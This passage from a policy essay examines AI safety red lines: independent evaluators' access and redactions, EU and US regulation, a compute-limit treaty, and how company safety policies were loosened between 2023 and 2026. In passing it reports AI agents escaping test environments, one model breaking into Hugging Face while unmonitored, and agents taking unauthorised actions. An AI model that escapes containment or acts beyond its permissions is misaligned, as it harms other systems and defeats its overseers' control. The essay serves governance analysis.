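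The chair of a UK parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because these could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The public therefore has to take the conclusion on trust, though it is at least trusting METR rather than the company. A government regulator with a legal duty of secrecy could read the full version without passing it to competitors, which would be better than full publication or none.

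OpenAI's terms have different gaps. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are often the strongest. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

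### Who pays and appoints the checker

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI either, but OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve each member of Transluce's team.

An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it checks, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also says the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR's openness about the redactions is some evidence against that. The point about revocation is harder to answer, because an evaluator that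 needs the company's permission to return has a reason to be careful about what it writes.

Commercial evaluators have another conflict of interest. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI, so a finding that kept a leading model off the market could hurt its clients. Anthropic acknowledges that this work has no settled funding system.

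Experience with pollution audits suggests that how auditors are appointed makes a large difference. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which auditors were instead assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved alone.

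Anthropic proposed something similar in June 2026. Its legislative framework, summarised in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require developers to use at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping", where developers pick the most lenient one (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). However, random assignment needs a large pool of evaluators, and only a few organisations can currently test a frontier model well.

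### Who must act on a finding

The table compares the main arrangements in force. Only the European Commission can compel a developer to do anything.

| Checker | Access | Publication | Redaction or veto | Consequence of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | METR publishes its own reports | No veto; Anthropic can remove confidential details | None required by law |
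| OpenAI's four assessors | Models, records and staff relevant to each project | Varies by assessor | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish on internal-only models | None required by law; Transluce can go to a board committee |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share | The institute publishes some results | Depends on its agreement with the developer | Advice to the developer and ministers |
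| European Commission | Documents, and the model itself if needed | At the Commission's discretion, within secrecy rules | No veto; the law protects trade secrets | Required safeguards, restriction, recall or a fine |

Transluce can raise a dispute with OpenAI's executives and then with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted findings. This is better than relying on publication alone, but the committee belongs to the organisation it oversees. The UK institute is independent of the developers, but its confirmation that Astra deserved a Critical rating came three months after the public got access and did not oblige anyone to act.

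The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and require access to the source code. It can fine a developer for refusing access. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

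The European Commission may soon use its enforcement powers under the AI Act. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and attacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the strongest enforcement powers in force would not cover one of the most dangerous stages of development. The Act also doesn't name a capability that requires a recall, and developers who sign the Code of Practice define their own risk tiers, so Europe has strong powers but no capability red line of its own.

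Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of verification is premature because companies rarely make structured safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. This is a serious objection to asking a checker to certify that a model is safe, but a weaker one to assigning narrower tasks. A checker can confirm that a model broke into a test network in all twelve attempts, that the tested version is the one on sale, or that the company kept a promised filter running. Drafters should give checkers as many of these narrow tasks as possible and leave the judgement about acceptable risk to an accountable official.

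### The United States

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

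The June withdrawal shows that a government can act within days if it already has the legal power, even if the law was written for another purpose. But it is a poor model for a red line. In November the administration was still refusing to release information on its testing framework, according to The Information, so the public can't compare one decision with the next. A developer that doesn't know which capability will lead to a withdrawal can't prepare safeguards for it, and may conclude that good relations with officials matter more than test results.

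In late September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

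The newsletter Transformer compared the three major proposals before Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

| Measure | Status | What it uses as a line |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | In force, voluntary | No public threshold |
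| Export controls on two Anthropic models | Applied in June 2026 | Officials' discretion |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Duties to audit and oversee, with no reported capability limit |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | 10²⁶ training operations, to decide who is covered |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Proposed | Regulator can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |
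| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Proposed | Regulator must approve advanced models before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Regulator can block dangerous models and require limits on the growth of capabilities |

The exact number in this table determines which developers have duties, but the power to stop a model depends on judgement. Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that even the number has no strong technical basis. No model had reached 10²⁶ operations when the Biden administration chose that threshold in 2023, and Epoch AI expects more than 200 to exceed it by 2030. Maldonado wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. The European Commission can already amend its threshold by itself, but California's agency can only recommend a change.

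Of the three proposals, the MONITOR Act deals best with irreversible harm, because the regulator decides before release. It would not by itself stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to covering internal use, because it would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and models took much less time than that to go from never beating AISI's hardest network to beating it in every completed run.

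### What the companies want in law

Amodei published an outline for legislation on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must test the models and undergo audits.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The industry must pace the advance of the frontier.

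The most concrete of these is the speed limit, a waiting period before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

If each model takes 90 days to build with its predecessor's help, a 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 104 days and slows progress by 13 percent. Waits of 60 and 90 days slow it by 40 and 50 percent. These are upper limits, because engineers can keep working with the older model during the wait.

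A waiting period is easy to measure, since two inspectors with the same records will count the same number of days. It is also easy to game unless the law defines what counts as a new model. A developer that updates one model every week might never trigger the wait, or might begin it with an early version and use the finished one as soon as it ends. And a wait that expires automatically isn't a red line on capability, because the developer may proceed whatever it learns in the meantime. To turn the wait into a red line, legislators would have to choose the tests that a model must pass during it and decide who can extend it. The other four principles need similar choices, above all what level of assessed risk requires a developer to stop and how to measure the pace that the fifth principle would limit.

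Karpf objects to letting the company currently winning the race design the race's rules. Anthropic would probably find a rule modelled on its own practice easier to follow than its rivals would. That is a reason to examine the details closely, but a rule that is convenient for its author can also be good for the public.

OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. Human control is harder to write into law than a waiting period. Inspectors could disagree about whether an engineer who approves a hundred AI-written changes an hour controls any of them. A law requiring human control would have to list the decisions people must make themselves and explain how to tell a real review from a formality.

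### Checking other countries

A national law can't stop a developer abroad. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, drafted a treaty to address this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's.

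Verification would rely mainly on AI chips. Countries would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. Sixteen H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and nearly five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the size limit could therefore do a small run in secret, but a banned run would take too long to be useful. With 1,000 chips, a banned run would take about 29 days.

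Governments are likely to object to the loss of secrecy. To confirm that a data centre isn't training a banned model, inspectors need some evidence of what its chips are doing, but the same building may hold military work, customers' files and trade secrets. Anthropic would not show its redacted evidence to a committee of the British Parliament, so American companies are unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors. Inspectors could measure electricity use or restrict the connections between chips instead of examining the work itself, but nobody has yet shown that these methods would work against a government determined to cheat.

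Enforcement is weaker still, because no court can fine the United States or China. Other countries in the treaty can impose sanctions, threaten force or leave, and leaving would restart a race in which the country that cheated has a head start. Early detection matters more here than the size of the penalty. If inspectors visit a hidden 1,000-chip site every three months, they have about a one-in-three chance of arriving during a 29-day training run. Otherwise they will arrive before the run starts or after someone has copied the finished model elsewhere.

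The treaty would also leave existing models in use, including many far above its limit on computation. GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about twenty times as much computation to train as the treaty would allow. Nobody can recall models whose files are already public. Countries without a strong model of their own would have to accept a lasting disadvantage, which would give them a reason not to join.

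Better training methods would weaken this limit over time, as they would any limit on computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. This ban is the hardest part to verify, because a new training method can begin as a few pages of mathematics and needs no large building. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI or hardware could make the agreement less effective, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

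Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He prefers that the US coordinate with China while keeping its export controls. The two governments have so far taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't require either government to open its data centres to the other, which probably made it much easier to agree on.

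## How red lines weaken over time

A red line erodes when it loses force because people reinterpret it, revise it or stop enforcing it, or because it no longer fits the technology. After that, inspectors and penalties can't hold a developer to it. Erosion differs from gaming, in which a developer changes the test result but not the threshold.

Some changes are justified, because the people who wrote thresholds in 2023 were mostly thinking about chatbots and had to guess at the rest. Four questions help to separate a justified revision from erosion:

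- Did the change come before or after a model got close to the line?
- What new evidence supported it?
- Who decided, and did they gain from a looser line?
- Did protection against the harm fall?

Suppose a developer must add safeguards once its model helps 20 in 100 novices complete a stand-in task, and the developer then raises that limit to 30. The change is probably justified if the best model so far helps only 5, a laboratory study has shown that the task is much easier than the dangerous activity it represents, and an outside panel agrees. If the developer's new model helps 19 and its only argument is that competitors are catching up, the change is erosion. Late timing alone is weak evidence of erosion, since people often learn most about a threshold when a model approaches it, but a late change deserves suspicion when it comes with no new evidence about the danger.

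### Five ways to lose a line

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling described how a limit can weaken gradually, and joked that a child must have invented "salami tactics". A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little. Because no single move seems worth a punishment, the parent is soon calling out not to swim too far.

A numerical limit can weaken in the same way. If critics object only when a company loosens a limit by 10 percent or more, a company that loosens it by 9 percent at each revision will nearly double it in eight revisions (1.09⁸ is about 1.99) without drawing an objection. Critics would notice if they compared each version with the original instead of the previous one.

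A line also weakens when someone crosses it and nothing happens. In August 2012 President Barack Obama said that "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being moved or used in Syria would cross a US red line and change his calculus. By June 2013 the White House had concluded that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale several times, killing 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising military support to the opposition. That August, a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people by the US government's count. Obama prepared air strikes, asked Congress to approve them, and then accepted a Russian proposal for Syria to give up its stockpile.

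Obama had not said how many chemical weapons would cross the line or what he would do if Syria crossed it. The small attacks could therefore pass as less than "a whole bunch", and almost any response would have been consistent with what he said. The deal did remove about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, probably more than air strikes could have destroyed. But Syria used sarin again in 2017, and many governments concluded that an American red line was negotiable.

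People can also get used to violations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster. Engineers had designed the joints of the booster rockets so that hot gas would not damage the rubber seals. When gas damaged a seal on the second flight, in 1981, they studied the damage, decided that enough rubber remained, and accepted the risk. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe landing seemed to confirm the decision. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers who feared the effect of cold on the seals had to argue against a risk that had been accepted for years. Their managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed the rules.

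Anthropic's first year under its own policy was a much milder case. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and had not designed one set of tests to establish the sixfold safety margin it had promised. It judged the risk minimal each time. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Its reasons included that rushed tests were worse tests and that nobody could calculate the margin with confidence. Still, Anthropic had departed from its rules without harm and then changed them to fit what it had done.

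Some limits contain an escape clause that depends on what competitors do. In the London Naval Treaty of 1936, Britain, France and the United States limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but allowed themselves to go further if other countries did. Japan had walked out of the talks and would not disclose its plans. The three countries raised the limits to 16-inch guns in 1937 and 45,000 tons in 1938, without knowing how big the Japanese ships were. They were right to suspect Japan, which was building ships of more than 60,000 tons. But Japan's secrecy was enough to trigger the change, and the least restrained navy ended up setting everyone's limit. AI companies also know little about their rivals' unreleased models.

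Finally, a line can weaken without anyone changing it. The maximum US fine for a serious workplace safety violation stayed at $7,000 from 1990 to 2016, while inflation removed more than two fifths of its value. Similarly, computation thresholds weaken as training becomes more efficient. The first three questions of the test can't detect this because they examine changes to the line. Someone therefore has to check regularly whether protection has fallen.

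### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, came closest to a set of self-imposed red lines. In it, Anthropic promised to pause whenever its ability to build stronger models "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for them. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe.

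In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. Version 2.0 of its policy let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. It also turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint", so that reaching it would trigger more tests instead of stronger safeguards. Other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research and began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance.

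In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building a model at the level below. It said that capabilities don't come in neat levels.

The timing of version 2.2 is harder to defend. Among insiders, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated" employees working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. On 14 May 2025, the company also excluded all other employees working for a state and any sophisticated insider acting alone. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that a novice was more likely to get help with a weapon by tricking the public model than from a stolen copy, and that few employees could steal a copy. Both points are plausible, but the company cited no new evidence and could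 have made them a year earlier. If it had not changed the text, it would have had to meet a harder standard or delay the release.

#### Version 3.0

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy, which removed the lower threshold and kept only the higher one, for AI that compresses two years of progress into one year.

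The biggest change was that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It also moved its strictest security requirements into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with all mention of cyber operations. Williams and Freund point out that cyber had never been a full category with its own threshold, only a capability under "active assessment". Anthropic didn't explain the removal. In April it released Claude Mythos Preview, which completed AISI's simulated network attack.

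The company kept its existing safeguards and added two kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from the company's models, including some it uses only internally. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

Anthropic employees had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025, according to Drake Thomas, who works there. The company therefore didn't come up with the rewrite in response to the February results. But it could have published its plans while its models were still far from the thresholds, which would have given outsiders a year to object.

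#### A threshold that kept changing

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times in the next five months. Some changes strengthened outside control. Version 3.2, for example, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

The remaining threshold for AI research changed twice. In April Anthropic specified that the pace of progress itself had to double, not just researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought. Doubling progress is harder because researchers also need computing power. In July Anthropic added that progress must actually speed up, so the threshold isn't crossed if AI only prevents a slowdown, even a large one. Each clarification ruled out a reading under which a model could have crossed the threshold sooner.

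The July version took effect on the 8th. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later examined the models that Anthropic had on 15 July and found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold", but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

Anthropic eventually declared that it had crossed the line. According to a news briefing by Ghosts in the Machine, *Anthropic: We May Imminently Cross Our Own Red Line* (2026), the company warned in a stock filing on 2 November that it might be about to meet the threshold and might rewrite the policy. In a filing on 10 November, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It still did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos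 5.2, had crossed the line by itself.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its first *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. In the new version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left it to the company's ordinary usage rules. OpenAI also moved autonomous replication, nuclear weapons and radiological weapons to its list of research topics, which have no thresholds.

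The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework added a clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit the exception, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

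On 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework. It explained that a document largely written in 2023 no longer fitted its systems, as Constantin reported. This time there was new evidence, because an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. The company had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. So far protection has increased. In September, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level. The test of the rewrite will be whether it keeps that level and its requirements.

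In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its framework to describe its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It also dropped a threshold for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves. In September 2025, it broadened the framework by adding a level for harmful manipulation.

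Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies removed or downgraded their thresholds for self-replication and added or widened clauses that let them lower safeguards in response to competitors. If one careless developer releases a dangerous model, a second company may lower its safeguards in response, and a third can then cite both to justify lowering its own. Protection could fall across the industry even if each company followed its own policy.

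| Change | How close a model was | Main reason given | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025: adoption may depend on others | No crossing announced | Protection works only if all developers adopt it | Lower if used |
| OpenAI, April 2025: allowance for competitors | OpenAI had called its models close to helping novices with biological threats | Others may release without safeguards | Lower if used |
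| Anthropic, May 2025: fewer insiders covered | Standard first applied eight days later | Theft by insiders adds little to this risk | Lower |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no promise to pause | Two weeks after a threshold became hard to rule out | Ambiguous tests, competition and politics | Unchanged for current models, lower for future ones |
| Anthropic, July 2026: research threshold narrowed | METR thinks models a week later may have crossed an early-warning line | The threshold was meant to catch runaway progress | Slightly lower |
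| OpenAI, August 2026: rewrite announced | Eleven days after OpenAI could not rule out Critical | A real break-in, and an outdated text | Higher so far, with no new text yet |

The table has no column for who decided, because the answer is the company every time.

### The case for version 3.0

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. The thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial it had supported still gave unclear results, partly because stronger models had appeared before the trial ended. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but a company has a weak case for asking others to stop when it is unsure whether its own model is dangerous.

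The second reason was the political climate. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models reached the thresholds, but the US government mostly had not. The third was that a single company probably couldn't provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. RAND had written that its highest security standard was not currently possible to meet and that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

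Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that if declaring a red line crossed forces a company to pause, everyone there has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. He felt that this pressure was distorting risk assessment. He also thinks that companies know too little about the future to choose good binding promises, and that a bad promise can divert effort from more useful safety work.

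All of this leads to a claim about total risk, which is that a pause by one developer may not reduce it. Suppose the developer's own models add a risk of *r* a year, while its safety research and example reduce the risk from each of *n* competitors by *s*. If it loses that influence by pausing, the pause reduces total risk only when

*r* > *n* × *s*

With four competitors and *r* at 1 percentage point, a pause helps if *s* is 0.2 points, because the world avoids 1 point of risk and loses only 0.8 points of protection. If *s* is 0.3, the pause raises total risk by 0.2 points. Nobody has measured *r* or *s*, and *s* could be negative. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that some safety researchers believe Anthropic has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement. If they are right, a pause would also lower the risk from competitors.

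### What the critics dispute

Few critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the company's candour and thought it better to break a promise openly and early than silently and late. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic was right to abandon it. Both still wanted Anthropic held to account for making the promise.

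They disagree with Anthropic's defenders mainly about what the company had promised. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, but Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. When someone complained in an online discussion that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were, not predicting that they would never move. Thomas concedes that Anthropic's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look much more "ironclad" than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. He still considers version 3.0 an improvement.

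Regardless of who is to blame, the promise's removal matters because other people acted on it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher in AI governance, argued that Anthropic had used the promise to answer critics, recruit people worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary commitments when some governments were considering stricter regulation. Thomas disputes parts of this and agrees with others. If the promise helped prevent regulation, removing it leaves the public worse off than if Anthropic had never made it.

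Critics also argue that AI companies can influence politics. One forum commenter wrote that Anthropic's leaders could help create the political will for a pause by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Williams and Freund argue more moderately that if the problem is that no company can act alone, then by its own logic Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation. Amodei's two essays in autumn 2026 partly did this, though he still opposes a halt.

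Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a line that can halt development, danger could rise so slowly that no single moment sets off an alarm. Version 3.0 could make this more likely, because readers have to compare successive long Risk Reports to notice the trend.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but later viewed it more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer more transparency in return. They preferred the third, but noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades itself and decides what to redact. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the transparency.

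Their most useful observation is that the policy's starting point has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The two policies would give similar results if every company knew what the others were doing, but Anthropic admits that it often won't know. In those cases the weaker safeguards now stay in place, whereas under the old policy the strong ones would have.

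Both sides largely accept that the thresholds were ambiguous, but ambiguity alone doesn't justify dropping the pause. When Anthropic faced an ambiguous result in May 2025, it added safeguards, as its policy required. The case for version 3.0 therefore depends on the claim about total risk and on whether a company may withdraw a promise after others have relied on it.

Anthropic declared a crossing in November 2026, which gave each side some support. Karnofsky's argument implied that a company would declare a crossing more readily if doing so had smaller consequences. The nearest equivalent threshold in version 2.2 would have required protection against state-backed thieves, or a pause, whereas a crossing under version 3.4 activates the two promises that depend on competitors and requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. Critics can fairly reply that the declaration was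 easy to make because it did not stop anything.

Three weeks later Anthropic announced the six-week delay to its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. It had also paused some training and testing around the start of September after noticing its agents take unauthorised actions, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026).

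No threshold required either pause. The pauses show that a company can slow down on its own, which weakens the claim that competition makes this impossible. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant sacrifice. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leaders are a few months apart, yet Nolan notes that the company's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement. A voluntary delay gives outsiders nothing to rely on next time. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but he specifies no measurement for deciding this and no judge other than the company.

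### How to slow erosion

A notice period would give outsiders time to object before a looser rule takes effect. At present, Anthropic can publish a new version of its policy as late as the day it takes effect. A 30-day notice period would have delayed the narrower security standard of May 2025 until 13 June, so the company would have had to meet the old standard or hold back Claude Opus 4 for three weeks. But notice won't stop a party determined to drop a commitment. The United States gave the required six months' notice before withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and it withdrew despite objections.

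Requiring an outsider's consent to loosen a red line is a stronger safeguard. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Giving the Trust a veto over any loosening would be a small change to the text, but its value would depend on the trustees. Mowshowitz doubts that they would stand up to the company, given who they are and what Anthropic has done before. A regulator would be more independent, though it might face political pressure to approve changes.

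The veto should apply only to loosening a red line, so that a company can still fix a dangerous gap the same day. There is a precedent in the US Clean Water Act, which since 1987 has generally barred regulators from renewing a discharge permit with weaker limits than before. It allows exceptions for technical mistakes and new information, but a revised test method does not count as new information. An AI rule probably couldn't be that strict, because the tests are still poor and some early thresholds will be wrong. But it could require the company to show that the new evidence concerns the danger and not just the cost of compliance.

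Under a one-way rule, companies will promise less because they can't easily take a promise back. Karnofsky has said that he would have argued for a far less ambitious first policy if he had known how binding people would consider it. This is a serious drawback for a voluntary policy, since the company can write a weaker one, but it matters less for a law, where the company doesn't choose the starting point.

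Somebody also has to decide which changes count as loosening. Anthropic described its April 2026 rewording of the AI research threshold as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. One practical test is to apply the old and new wordings to the same set of past and hypothetical models. If any model crosses the line under the old wording but not the new one, the change is a loosening and needs consent.

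Scheduled reviews are the best protection against outdated proxies, because they force someone to re-examine a threshold that would otherwise stay in place. They also create regular opportunities to weaken it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, too many for most outsiders to follow. Changes made on two fixed dates a year would be easier to follow. Drafters could also add a freeze that stops anyone from loosening a threshold while a model is inside its safety margin. A company that found a real mistake during a freeze could still ask the outside body for an exception.

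The easiest safeguard is to publish a comparison of each new version with the old one. Anthropic does more of this than most companies. It keeps a changelog, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists the changes since the previous report, including two revised thresholds. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of each goal that the company has completed or changed. But its policy page has marked-up comparisons for several minor updates and none for version 3.0, which changed the most. A company's own list of changes can also be incomplete. When OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, former employee Steven Adler noticed that its summary of the changes didn't mention that it had reduced its requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models.

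California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The justification is required only after the change. The requirement also may not cover every promise a developer makes, since Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework and keeps the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary document.

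The most informative way to compare an old threshold with its replacement would be for the company to report, for a year after the change, whether each new model would have crossed the old one. In August 2026, Anthropic could have told readers whether its models met the February, April and July versions of its AI research threshold. If the result was the same under all three, the revisions would look like honest clarification. If the models crossed only the February version, readers would know how much the rewording had mattered.
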